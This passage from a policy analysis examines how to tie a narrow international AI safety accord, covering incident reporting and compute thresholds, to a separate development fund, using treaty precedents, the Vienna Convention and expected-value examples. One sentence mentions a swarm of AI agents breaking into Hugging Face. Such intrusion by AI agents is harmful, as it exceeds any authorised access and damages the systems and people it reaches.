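It is unclear whether the unkept promise was the real cause. The European Union's *Black Sea Grain Initiative*, a statement condemning Russia's decision to leave, blamed Russia for creating the food crisis through its invasion and blockade. Russia also had a motive to leave whatever the UN delivered, because every cargo earned money for Ukraine. The memorandum may have been a reason, a bargaining tool or an excuse. The effect was the same for the people who depended on the grain, and a government that wants to leave an AI accord could use a late payment in any of these ways.

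The benefit track continued after the deal it was meant to secure had ended. Guterres pointed out that Russia had also ended its commitment in the memorandum to facilitate Ukrainian exports, yet his officials kept working on Russia's behalf. They were still holding consultations in Moscow in March 2025 (Interfax, 2025) and met for the last time that July, as the memorandum's three-year term was ending, according to UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025). The UN had good reasons to continue, because poor countries need Russian fertiliser. But a donor that keeps providing benefits for its own reasons has no leverage over a recipient that leaves the deal.

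### Comparing the four

| Case | Type of tie | Was participation won? | Did the benefit arrive? | Did the core text stay narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Political, with step-by-step exchange; assurances only after joining | Yes: it joined and gave up every warhead | Fuel, debt relief and dismantling aid did; the security assurances failed from 2014 | Yes, the treaty did not change |
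| Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | Political: texts adopted together, loose references in preambles | Yes, without a vote, though a majority already existed | No, there is still no zone | Yes, but the zone became a standing item at reviews |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Political and very loose: an offer timed for the talks | Yes, mostly for other reasons | Yes, nearly all the private money | Yes, though later decisions took up efficiency |
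| Black Sea grain deal, 2022 | Political: same-day signature, legal force expressly denied | Yes, for just under a year | In part, and the parties disagree on how much | Yes, until it lapsed |

The third column looks better than it should, because the table includes only packages that governments concluded. Poast avoided this problem by also collecting failed alliance talks. Two of the four cases concern the same treaty, and choosing a different case, such as NAFTA's side agreements on labour and the environment, might change the results. Four cases chosen this way can show how a political tie works or breaks, but not how often each happens.

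These cases also differ importantly from the AI case. Three of them added something to a treaty that already had many members, and the grain deal needed only three signatures. None of them used separate benefits to build a broad agreement from nothing, which is what the founders of an AI accord would be trying to do.

Ukraine's bargain worked as long as it did because both sides could count warheads and fuel rods and stop if the other fell behind. Incident reporting is harder to check, because a country that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding them. A donor could therefore tie payments to early steps, such as passing the law and staffing the office, more easily than to the reporting itself.

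The founders might also be in the UN Secretariat's position. A foreign ministry can promise time on a data centre, but a company owns the chips and another department issues the export licences. That department can change the terms as abruptly as the US Commerce Department did in November 2026.

Countries that join an AI accord for the benefits are in one way better placed than Ukraine, which gave up nuclear weapons it could never recover. A government that reports AI incidents can stop reporting them. If the promised compute does not arrive, it can give notice and leave with its laws, officials and hardware intact, unless the accord requires departing members to hand over their chips, as MIRI's draft would. Its departure might matter little to donors, though, because few such countries are as important to an AI accord as Ukraine was to the nuclear one.

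## Does leaving benefits out of the text keep the accord narrow?

In all four packages, the text of the core agreement changed only where its members openly amended it. But an agreement's scope can grow without a change to its text. The Middle East zone never entered the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet governments argued about it at one review conference after another. An AI accord could widen in five ways, and separate texts don't fully prevent any of them.

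| Route | Example in the imagined accord | Effect of keeping benefits in separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Members add a chapter on development aid | None in law, some delay in practice |
| Decisions of the members | A meeting decides that losing access to a foreign model is a "serious incident" | Slows it while the fund works |
| Interpretation | A tribunal reads a duty to "cooperate" as a duty to share technology | Slows it, and a good clause nearly blocks it |
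| Secretariat initiative | The incident office starts advising governments on AI strategy | Slows it if staff and money are separate too |
| Hostage bargaining | Members refuse to lower the compute threshold until donors pay | Almost none |

### Amendments and decisions

Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows the parties to a treaty to amend it whenever they agree, so members could sign the short text and add a development chapter a year later. A government that dislikes the change has some protection under Article 40 because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. But a state that joins afterwards normally joins the amended version, so mainly the early signatories could keep the narrow accord.

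Leaving benefits out does cause some delay. In *Linkages*, an article on trade law, Leebron (2002) points out that joining two subjects can raise questions that neither raised alone. Governments that wanted to bring human rights into trade rules would first face a hard negotiation over which rights mattered enough. Members of the accord would likewise have to settle whose needs came first and what kind of help counted before linking benefits to it. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided most of this when they added HFCs, because their fund and its rules were already in the treaty.

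Members can adopt decisions more easily than amendments, because decisions usually need no ratification. The accord's members would probably meet every year and issue guidance on what they have to report. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements among the parties about how to read it. If the members agreed that a country's sudden loss of an AI service was a serious incident, a company's decision to close an account would become a safety matter. A separate fund makes this less likely, since a government can take a complaint about access to the fund's board. If the fund has run out of money, though, the accord's annual meeting may be the only place where donors and recipients still meet.

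### An office with little to do

An accord needs some staff, if only to receive reports. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organizations pursue their own agendas and gain influence through the routine work of making rules, defining tasks and sorting cases into categories. One example is the UN refugee agency, whose authority grew over the years. An incident office would have to design a reporting form, and if the form had a box for discriminatory outcomes, the office would begin to collect cases that no government had agreed to report. The paper's evidence comes from case studies, which can show how this happens but not how often.

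In *To Reform the World*, Sinclair traces similar growth in three organisations, including the International Labour Organization between the world wars. He argues that organisations have expanded their powers without formally amending their founding treaties.

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements describe what new staff will do, which may differ from what an organisation's founding treaty mentions. Liu compared organisations before and after two events that made a subject urgent, the Paris climate process and the release of ChatGPT. Organisations without a mandate for climate or AI moved into the subject only when their most powerful member state cared about it, and they retreated when that state lost interest. For example, organisations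 dominated by the United States did less on climate after Trump won the 2016 election.

By this logic, an incident office that depended on American money would be unlikely to drift into development work, at least under an administration that already warns about global governance. It could still drift towards something Washington wanted, such as tracking smuggled chips. Liu's model assumes one dominant state, but an AI accord would probably have two that disagree.

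Staff may also go further than their main sponsor likes. In 2023 an American Treasury official said the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "should not be experts on climate issues". Two years later Bessent, who now leads the American side of the talks with China, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's core work. Former senior IMF officials told Liu that its leaders look for other things to do when there is no financial crisis. An accord on rare disasters would have many quiet years, especially if it worked, and its staff might do the same.

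A separate fund keeps development projects, the most tempting extra work, away from the incident office, but a lack of expertise won't keep the office out of other fields. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* describes how UNESCO's staff moved into bioethics without any relevant expertise by recruiting outside specialists, and argues that this works only when states are not deadlocked over the subject. States would often be deadlocked over AI, which would do more to keep the accord narrow than most clauses could.

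### Hostage bargaining

If recipients had a veto like the one developing countries hold under the Montreal Protocol, they could block a lower compute threshold until donors paid what they had promised, even if the two were not linked in any text. Trachtman (2002), writing about trade, observes that governments link issues "either politically or legally" whenever they find it useful.

Separate texts may make it a little harder for states to bargain for benefits in return for supporting the accord. Leebron cites political scientist Robert Keohane's view that putting related issues under different regimes can make side payments and linkages less feasible. The officials who want compute may work in a science ministry and never attend the accord's meetings. But a foreign ministry usually oversees both instruments and can coordinate them if it is determined to.

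Separate tracks can also merge before anyone signs. When world trade talks began in 1986, governments put services in a formally separate negotiating group because many developing countries did not want them on the agenda. The separation ended when the countries that wanted services rules insisted on a single package. In 1994 the services agreement became an annex to the treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and every member had to accept it. Leebron notes that many of the governments in the older trade system would not have joined a services agreement on its own.

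### Would a tribunal read the fund into the accord?

The Vienna Convention supplies the usual rules for interpreting treaties. The United Nations counts 119 parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. If governments sign the accord and the fund's charter in the same week, a recipient could later claim that the accord itself entitles it to help.

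A tribunal would first consider whether the two texts were one treaty or two. Article 2 of the convention allows a single treaty to consist of "two or more related instruments". If the same governments signed both texts and each text referred to the other, a lawyer could argue that the texts formed one treaty. Different memberships and separate exit clauses would weaken that argument.

Even if there were two treaties, the charter might still be part of the accord's context. Under Article 31, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and two kinds of outside document. The first is an agreement relating to the treaty that all its parties made in connection with its conclusion. The charter would not qualify as this kind if some members of the accord never signed it. The second is an instrument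 that one or more parties made in connection with the treaty's conclusion and that the rest accepted as related to the treaty. A charter signed only by donors and recipients could qualify as this kind, particularly if every government endorsed a communiqué on signing day that called the two texts a package.

Documents that fail both tests can still have some influence on how the accord is read. A General Assembly resolution, for example, does not fit either test well because it is an act of the Assembly. But Article 32 lets a tribunal consider the circumstances in which governments concluded the treaty, to confirm a meaning or settle an ambiguous one. Later practice also counts if it shows that the parties agree on a reading. If the accord's meeting thanked donors each year for "implementing the accord", a recipient could cite this as evidence that the parties read the accord as covering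 benefits.

Context affects what the accord's words mean, but it does not add a duty to pay. A rule to report within 72 hours leaves little to interpret, and no charter would turn it into a promise to supply chips. An article under which members "shall cooperate to prevent serious incidents" is vaguer, so a government could cite the charter as context and argue that cooperation includes technical help.

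Two trade disputes show how unpredictable this can be. In 1994 a panel considered an American ban on tuna from fleets that killed dolphins and refused to use environmental treaties to interpret the trade rules. Leebron calls its reasoning opaque because it was unclear whether the problem was that only some trade members had joined those treaties or simply that they were separate agreements. Four years later, in a case about shrimp nets that killed sea turtles, the WTO's Appellate Body consulted several environmental conventions, including two that the United States had not ratified. They helped it decide that "exhaustible natural resources", a phrase from 1947, covered living animals. An outside text can therefore widen a treaty's meaning even if some of the treaty's members never accepted that text.

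### If donors stop paying

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as repudiating a treaty or violating a provision of that treaty essential to its purpose. A donor that fails to pay the fund may have breached the charter, but it has not breached the accord, so Article 60 gives recipients no right to stop reporting incidents.

If a tribunal decided that the accord and the charter were one treaty, the result could change. A recipient specially affected by the missing payment could suspend the accord, but only between itself and the donor that failed to pay. The recipient would still owe reports to every other member. It would normally have to give three months' notice, and it could lose the right to suspend if it knew of the breach and carried on as before. All the other members acting together could suspend or end the treaty, but they would be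 unlikely to do so over a late payment.

A recipient also could not easily rely on Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstance. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change and the change transforms their remaining duties. Donors miss payments often enough that a recipient could hardly call a missed payment unforeseen, and filing an incident report takes the same work whether or not the fund is solvent.

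However, the customary rules on countermeasures, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, can still link the accord to a separate benefit-sharing instrument. A state injured by a breach may respond by withholding a different duty that it owes to the wrongdoer, provided the response is proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. If the charter legally obliged a donor to pay and the donor did not, a recipient might lawfully withhold incident reports from that donor until it paid. Breaking a political pledge would not justify this response, because it breaches no legal obligation. A legally binding promise of money therefore gives recipients a slightly better legal excuse to stop reporting, unless the accord expressly rules out countermeasures.

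### From NAFTA to the USMCA

The United States, Canada and Mexico finished negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1992 without chapters on labour or the environment. Bill Clinton, then running for president, supported it on condition that side agreements dealt with both. The three governments signed these separate texts in 1993, and they took effect with NAFTA on 1 January 1994.

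NAFTA's arrangement is the reverse of the AI design, with the benefits in the main text and the extra duties in side agreements. Each side agreement mainly required governments to enforce their own laws. Under the labour agreement, only complaints about child labour, minimum wages and workplace safety could reach arbitration. A complaint about the right to form a union could go no further than talks between ministers. No complaint reached arbitration under either agreement in 26 years.

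NAFTA's own text gained no labour or environment chapter in that time, so the separation held. But American unions and environmental groups thought the side agreements were too weak and wanted the same enforcement that investors and exporters had. Later American trade deals came closer to what they wanted. A deal with Jordan in 2000 put labour and environmental duties in the main text, and in 2007 congressional Democrats and the Bush administration agreed that new trade agreements should enforce such duties in the same way as other obligations.

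The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has full chapters on labour and the environment, and both fall under its general dispute procedure. House Democrats had refused to pass it without tougher enforcement, and won a mechanism that lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory. The United States first used this mechanism in 2021, over a union vote at a General Motors plant in Silao.

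Side texts therefore kept the main agreement narrow until its members reopened it. People disappointed by the weak side texts then asked for their concerns to be included in the stronger main agreement. Recipients of an AI fund that paid late might make the same request. Enforcement itself attracts such requests. An essay in the *Illinois Law Review Online Symposium on “Retooling Trade Agreements”* describes how the WTO's successful dispute procedure appealed to human rights and environmental advocates because it offered firmer enforcement than their own fields had. An accord that only requires incident reports would attract fewer such requests than one with inspections and penalties.

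Bargaining power also affects whether an accord stays narrow. In North America, the country that wanted the wider text had the market the others needed. The same effort failed at the WTO, which has many members and usually decides by consensus. *Reconstructing Linkage Discourse* (2005) describes some 25 years in which American, Canadian and European governments tried to link trade law to labour standards, and calls the result a stalemate. Poor countries that wanted development benefits in an AI accord would have much less leverage than the United States had over Mexico. On this evidence, the frontier states are more likely than the recipients to widen the accord. For instance, a future American government might want it to include rules on human rights or intellectual property.

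### Drafting protections

Drafters have several ways to make widening harder, and each has a weakness.

The simplest way to keep the accord narrow is a closed list of subjects. The accord would name the risks it covers and forbid its meetings and staff to take up any others. But governments can read the words on a list broadly, as in the turtle example. A government that depended on a foreign supplier might argue that "loss of control" included losing control of its own public services. Tight definitions prevent this but leave gaps in what the accord covers. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on making AI agents obey treaties, warns that states or their agents could exploit legal loopholes in AI agreements.

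A no-context clause deals with interpretation and might read: "No other instrument forms part of this accord or of its context, whether or not governments concluded it at the same time." The charter would carry a matching sentence. States can generally agree on their own rules of interpretation, so a tribunal would probably respect the clause. The members could still agree on a wider reading later, and a tribunal might look at the circumstances of signing if a term was unclear. The clause also has a political drawback, because recipients who hear on signing day that the fund and the accord belong together will find that the accord's text contradicts this.

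The charter should also state that it is subject to the accord. Under Article 30, when two successive treaties on the same subject conflict, the later one normally prevails among states that have joined both. A charter signed a month after the accord, with a broad promise of access to compute, might therefore override a limit in the accord. If the charter includes this statement, the accord prevails, and nothing has to be added to the safety rules.

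Separate staff and budgets make it harder for a secretariat to widen the accord's agenda on its own initiative. The accord's members would pay fixed dues, and its office could not accept gifts earmarked for new projects, because donors could use them to add their preferred subjects to the agenda. But two offices would cost more than one and hold twice as many meetings, and Zambia's complaint about paying for delegates would apply to both sets of meetings. To save money, governments might house the accord's office inside an existing UN body, which would bring that body's other concerns into the accord's work.

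The accord's amendment rules could require every member's consent to add a subject. This would stop a majority from adding a development chapter, but it would push members who want a broader accord to expand it through decisions and interpretation, where the bar is lower. It would also let any member demand concessions in return for consenting to changes the accord needs.

An expiry date forces governments to decide again whether they want the accord in its current form. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that the typical agreement in a random sample of treaties has a limited term, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones. But governments often renew an agreement along with anything added to it since it began. The General Assembly created the UN refugee agency for three years from 1951, then extended it repeatedly while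 its work spread far beyond the Europeans it first served, and removed the time limit in 2003. Renewal is also the best time for a government to withhold its agreement until it gets something else it wants, as the Arab states understood before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995. The USMCA will end in 2036 unless all three governments confirm that they want to continue, and each joint review, the first of which fell due in July 2026, gives them a chance to make new demands.

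### When widening is necessary

Some widening of the accord's scope would be good for safety. The Montreal Protocol on ozone would have failed if it had covered only the chemicals listed in 1987, and AI changes faster than refrigerants do. A definition of loss of control written in 2024, with one system in mind, might not clearly have covered the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face. The compute threshold will also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the drafters make the text too hard to change, governments will take new risks to another forum or ignore them.

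This argument supports adding risks to the accord, but not development aid. The accord could let a large majority change technical details, such as the threshold and the definition of an incident, without a new ratification, as the Montreal Protocol's members can with existing limits. Adding a new kind of risk would take an amendment, binding only those who ratified it, and adding any other subject would need unanimity. A wary government would then know in advance which changes could bind it against its will. It might still object, because a lower threshold could bring hundreds of its companies under the rules.

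Members would also disagree about what counts as a risk. Some governments consider mass unemployment a severe AI risk, and they have a reasonable case, but if a safety accord covered it, members would soon be discussing wages and taxes. Limiting the accord's list of risks to physical harm and loss of control would exclude both unemployment and persuasion.

Training is harder to classify. A course that teaches a small country's engineers to protect model weights from theft reduces a risk on the accord's list, but it is also the kind of help the fund exists to provide. If the accord's office ran the course, recipients could fairly ask why it shouldn't also teach the engineers to build models.

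## How tightly should the two tracks be tied?

Even if the drafters keep training courses out of the accord's office, they must still decide how closely to tie the accord to the fund that pays for those courses. A loose tie protects the short text but may attract few members. More would join if the tie were tight, but a budget fight in a donor's parliament could then disrupt the safety rules.

The sample government from the joining formula allows a rough comparison of ways to tie the two tracks. It loses 3 units a year by joining without help, and the benefit is worth 10. The probabilities in this comparison are invented, so the ranking matters more than the totals.

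### Five ties, from loosest to tightest

Governments could sign the accord and pledge money to a fund on the same day, with neither text mentioning the other. Donors might still lean slightly towards members. If a member has a 55% chance of receiving the benefit and an outsider has 45%, the sample government still loses 2 by joining. The foundations' pledge before the Kigali talks on refrigerants was tied to them about this loosely.

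In a joint political declaration, leaders would name both texts and state that donors intend to favour members. If that moves the chances to 70% and 30%, the government gains 1. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, describes public promises as a way of "tying hands", because audiences at home and abroad may punish a leader who breaks them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Voters may care no more about a promise to a small country's AI regulator. Patell and Guest also point out that a government's intentions change when its personnel do.

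A one-way condition goes into the fund's charter, so the accord need not mention the fund. The strictest form lets only accord members apply. This reduces an outsider's chance of funding to zero but leaves a member's at 70%, because the rule doesn't make donors more reliable. The government gains 4, compared with the 6 worked out earlier for a firm legal tie, which assumed donors who nearly always pay. Donors lose the freedom to fund a friendly country that stays outside the accord, and some foreign ministries will dislike that.

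An escrow makes the donors' promise more believable because donors hand the money to a trustee, such as the World Bank, which releases it once enough states have ratified the accord. If this raises a member's chance of being paid to 90% and the fund is still for members only, the government gains 6.

Patell and Guest consider escrow for a much harder promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see three difficulties. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could keep the promise until then and break it afterward. Nobody knows how big the deposit should be, since a sum that matters today might be trivial to a country that AI had made rich. And a country with such AI might take the deposit back by force. A development fund avoids most of these difficulties, because the trustee pays the money out to recipients and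 the deposit doesn't have to deter a great power. But escrow protects only the money that donors have already put in.

The tightest tie is a clause in the accord itself that ends a recipient's safety duties if the money does not arrive. The government then bears the cost of membership only in years when it is paid. With a 70% chance of payment and nothing for outsiders, its expected gain is 0.7 × (2 − 5 + 10), or 4.9. That is only 0.9 more than under the members-only fund, and less than under the escrow. Fear of triggering the clause might make donors more likely to pay, which would raise the figure.

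That small improvement would create serious problems. If a finance ministry paid late, incident reports would stop. Members would have to define what counts as payment, and would argue about it every year at meetings meant for safety. A donor that no longer wanted the accord could end the reporting by deliberately withholding payment.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on when states should relax limits on AI development, suggests that governments may have more confidence in an exit condition that has worked in an earlier treaty. The nearest precedent for a payment clause is the "depend upon" wording of the Montreal Protocol, which is softer and apparently untested. A sensible exit condition would also track whether AI had become safer, which a missed payment does not show.

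| Tie | Total for the sample government | Sovereignty cost | Risk of mission creep | If donors stop paying | If a member breaks the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day announcement | −2 | None | Very low | Nobody has a claim | Aid probably continues |
| Joint declaration | +1 | Almost none | Some, since a tribunal may use it to read the accord | Donors face embarrassment | Donors may cut aid if they wish |
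| Members-only fund | +4 | Small; members come to rely on the money | Low, since only the charter mentions the accord | Members still owe reports | It can lose the money |
| Members-only fund with escrow | +6 | Small for members, larger for donors | Low | Members still owe reports but receive what is on deposit | It can lose later payments |
| Duties that lapse without payment | +4.9 | Large for frontier states | High, since the accord has to define payment | Reporting stops | It can lose the money |

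For a narrow accord, the best combination is a condition in the fund's charter backed by a modest escrow. A joint declaration can accompany them if the accord contains the no-context clause, which stops a tribunal from treating the declaration as part of the accord.

### A design for the imagined accord

Suppose donors pledge $3 billion, the UN's target for its proposed fund, over five years. Guterres has described that sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026).

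The money pays for 60 national programmes at $10 million a year each. About 120 developing countries are eligible, and half of them join the accord. The charter reserves 42 programmes for members and leaves 18 for outsiders, whom the fund's board chooses by need. A member's chance is therefore 42 in 60, or 0.7, and an outsider's is 18 in 60, or 0.3. The odds are the same as under the joint declaration, but here they are set by a written rule that donors can't quietly drop. The sample government gains 1 by joining, compared with 7 if all 60 programmes went to members. The 18 open places make the offer much weaker, but the charter includes them because some of the poorest countries will not join.

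#### When the accord and the money start

The accord takes effect once ten states have ratified it, including the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept reporting duties that the other escapes. Naming states is risky. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 named 44 that all had to ratify, and it has still not taken effect. Requiring ratifying states to hold a minimum share of the world's computing power would only make the same problem less obvious. On 2025 figures for GPU clusters, any threshold above 25% of the world total would require the United States to ratify, and any threshold above 85% would require China as well.

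Donors deposit the first $600 million on the day the accord takes effect, but the trustee releases it only when the fortieth state ratifies. If that hasn't happened within two years, the donors get the deposit back.

Countries without large data centres must obey the accord's prohibitions as soon as they join, but they have until the end of the third year to start reporting incidents. The accord fixes this date without tying it to money. Leaving takes a year's notice, so if the deposit is returned at the end of year two, a government can still leave before its reporting begins. This gives it much of the protection that a lapse clause would.

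If the fortieth state ratifies at the end of the first year, the schedule looks like this.

| End of year | Donors and trustee | What a member must have done to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Donors deposit the first $600 million | Nothing is due |
| 1 | Trustee releases the first tranche; donors deposit the second | Ratified the accord |
| 2 | Trustee releases the second; donors deposit the third | Passed a reporting law |
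| 3 | Trustee releases the third; donors deposit the fourth | Staffed a reporting office |
| 4 | Trustee releases the fourth; donors deposit the fifth | Taken part in a practice incident |
| 5 | Trustee releases the fifth and last | Taken part in another one |

Outsiders with a programme follow ordinary development milestones instead. For members, the fund's board can confirm each step from public records, and the accord's office only has to publish a list of parties, so neither has to audit the other. The board should never pay by the number of incidents reported or reward a clean record, because governments might invent incidents or hide them.

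A member that passes no law by the end of the second year doesn't receive the second tranche. The board holds that member's share for twelve months and then offers it to the next applicant. A member that leaves the accord gets nothing after its notice period ends, though it may compete for one of the 18 open places like any other outsider.

Under the deposit rule, donors always deposit a year ahead, which matches the notice period. In the bargaining example, a year's notice lowered the most a donor would willingly pay from 10.8 to 9.7, less than the benefit of 10. With deposits, the recipient learns of a default a year before the money stops, so it can give notice at once and leave the accord as the last payment ends. This restores the donor's limit to 10.8, but only if the recipient's threat to leave is believable, which it may not be after the recipient has paid for a law and an office.

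#### The compute programme

The compute programme has its own contract with cloud companies and is open only to universities and public agencies in member states. If it provided 5,000 H100 chips, which would have cost about $155 million to buy at the 2025 price, it would supply nearly 44 million chip-hours a year, enough for some 430 projects at the cap of 100,000 hours each. Even if every chip were used to train a single model, the cluster would take about nineteen months to reach the accord's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would reach 10²⁴ in six days, so the cap on project hours would matter a great deal if members lowered the threshold.

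Chip-hours cannot be stored, but an arrangement that Patell and Guest suggest might work instead. A country keeps some of its chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and uses them remotely, and the host can seize them if the country breaks its promise. A donor could place the programme's chips in a regional centre on these terms and use them itself when they are idle.

### When only 60% of the money arrives

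Now suppose that donors pay $1.8 billion of the $3 billion. The fund can support 36 programmes instead of 60. If the board cuts members and outsiders in proportion, a member's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.42 and an outsider's from 0.3 to 0.18. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, and the total becomes

2 − 5 + 0.24 × 10 = −0.6

The government that gained 1 by joining now loses 0.6. Keeping all 60 programmes but funding each at 60% gives the same calculated result, because the benefit falls from 10 to 6 while the gap stays at 0.4. It is probably worse in practice, because a data centre that is only 60% built may be useless.

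The government breaks even if 75% of the pledged money is paid. The United States is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget. If it pledged that share of this fund and paid none of it, the government's total would be +0.12, and one more small default would push the total below zero.

The charter can set the order of cuts in advance. With 36 programmes left, giving 30 to members and 6 to outsiders gives members a 0.5 chance and outsiders 0.1, and the total returns to +1. Giving all 36 to members raises their chance to 0.6 and the total to +3. The reduced fund would then attract members better than the full one did, but outsiders would get nothing. The 30–6 split is easier to defend, though it still cuts outsiders' places by two-thirds and members' by less than a third.

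The compute programme gives some protection because its money comes from other budgets. If it is worth 2 units to a member with a good university, and that member has a 70% chance of using it, it adds 1.4 units of expected value and raises the member's total from −0.6 to +0.8. It does nothing for a country whose university has no one to use the chips.

A shortfall in payments probably hurts recruitment more than retention. A government that has already passed its law and opened its office would save little by leaving, so it may stay and report with less care. Governments still deciding whether to join will look at the payment record and wait.

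### Two votes instead of one

With separate texts, a legislature can approve the safety duties without voting for aid. This matters in the United States, the hardest case among likely donors, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and foreign aid needs a spending law every year. Both chambers pass that law by simple majority, though the Senate's debate rules often require more votes.

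The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). It would have failed if six of the 69 had voted no. Part of the debate was about aid. Senator John Barrasso objected that China, as a "developing" country under the treaty, could receive money from the ozone fund, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Barrasso Scores Victory With Amendment That Prevents China From Receiving Preferential Status* (2022). In a declaration attached to its consent and printed in the Congressional Record, the Senate said that China is not a developing country and that the UN should not treat it as one.

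An AI accord with a fund in its text would lead to the same quarrel over which countries count as poor, with much less goodwill towards China than in 2022. Senators voting on a short accord about incident reports would not have to settle that question. A president could also join by executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds Senate vote, but a later president could leave just as easily.

If the aid isn't tied to the accord, it has to win funding on its own. The Trump administration asked Congress for 41% less money for diplomacy and foreign aid in the 2026 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025). Congress cut only 3.5%. But it had already cancelled $7.67 billion that it had approved for 2025, which emptied the account for voluntary contributions to international organisations. Congress put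 money back into that account for 2026. A voluntary AI fund would depend on this kind of money, so its recipients would have received nothing for 2025 and some money for 2026.

The president can also cut aid that Congress wants to spend. On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of approved spending, including $3.2 billion for development and $900 million for the UN, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025). Such a cancellation becomes law only if Congress passes it within 45 days of the request, as Center for Global Development's *The Pocket Rescission Gambit* explains. Trump sent his request so late that the budget year would end before the 45 days were up, and the money would expire unspent. No president had tried this since 1977, according to PBS.

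A treaty duty to pay might have protected the money a little better. The UN Charter obliges members to pay their dues, and although the administration requested nothing for the UN's regular budget in 2026, Congress approved $2.62 billion for dues and peacekeeping, slightly more than the year before. That protection may not last. The House bill for 2027 again has no money for the regular budget and cuts mandatory payments to the UN by $1.8 billion, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record.

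Under this design, a recipient's parliament could ratify the accord on condition that the money arrives, as Ukraine's parliament tried to do with its warheads in 1993. That condition would in effect add a lapse clause to the accord. The accord can forbid reservations, and in return the donors' legislatures should approve the first deposit before donors ask other parliaments to vote.

### Objections to a conditional fund

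Many aid officials would say that help should go to the countries that need it most, whatever their governments have signed. The United Nations plan for a global AI fund is "needs-based" in this sense. Conditions on aid also tend to multiply. According to the House Appropriations Committee, the House bill for 2027 would require officials allocating economic aid to consider a country's cooperation on migration, its support for Taiwan in international bodies and its UN votes. Once donors accept that signing an accord can qualify a country for aid, they may add other conditions.

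The design limits the damage but does not remove it. With equal chances, people in non-member countries would receive 30 programmes instead of 18, so the condition costs them 12 programmes worth $600 million. This is defensible only if the $3 billion is new money. If donors take it from existing health or schools budgets, they fund the accord at the expense of the poorest people in non-member countries, and the objection is right. The charter can at least limit the condition to ratification and the few steps in the schedule, so that no donor can add its own.

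Another complaint is that the fund shuts out the countries that worry safety officials most. A possible haven that refuses to join is less likely to get a grant, so its engineers may never learn how to protect a model from theft, and members lose a source of information about what happens there. The founders can partly address this by offering security training and an emergency contact line to every country, since a leak from a nonmember harms members too. This costs little and barely weakens the incentive to join.

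Paying likely havens extra would be a mistake. Governments would learn that a risky AI project brings them more money, and some might start one to be paid to stop. A rich haven would also ignore a $10 million programme. Refusing to sell it chips would work better, as long as the chip-making states are members of the accord.

Recipients object that a loose tie does not oblige anyone to keep the promise to share benefits. *Treaty-Following AI* expects states that lag in AI to worry that a leading state could withdraw its promises as its lead grew. The escrow protects recipients for only one year at a time, so in year two of the schedule they still have to trust donors to deposit the remaining $1.8 billion. Legally binding pledges, like those that back vaccine bonds, would cover more, but American administrations can rarely promise money that Congress has not appropriated. *Treaty-Following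 AI* also suggests that governments could build AI agents that refuse to break a treaty, which might make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable. That would not help here, because a legislature decides whether to pay and a political declaration contains no treaty duty for an agent to follow.

So the objection stands for the later years, but recipients can avoid giving more than they have received. In the design, they begin reporting only after three tranches, and by then their main loss would be the money spent on a law and an office. The accord also lets them withdraw.

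Some safety researchers would object to the whole arrangement, arguing that a safety accord should not wait for a development bargain. They have a good case. If negotiators spent two years on the fund before opening the accord for signature, the world's AI compute would grow about elevenfold at Stanford HAI's estimate of 3.3 times a year. The design avoids this delay by letting the accord take effect with ten states, whether or not the fund ever reaches its trigger.

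Starting early puts later members at a disadvantage, because donors have less reason to pay for their signatures once the accord is running, and the founders will already have written the rules. Developing countries that see this coming may refuse to discuss the accord until the fund is settled, as several Latin American governments did over farm trade in 1990. The founders could reduce that risk by publishing the fund's charter on the day they sign the accord, with the first deposit already approved, and by giving later members a vote on any change to the incident definition. Even if they have only a pledge to offer, the founders should still start, because the frontier states' duties are useful from the first day, whether or not other countries join.
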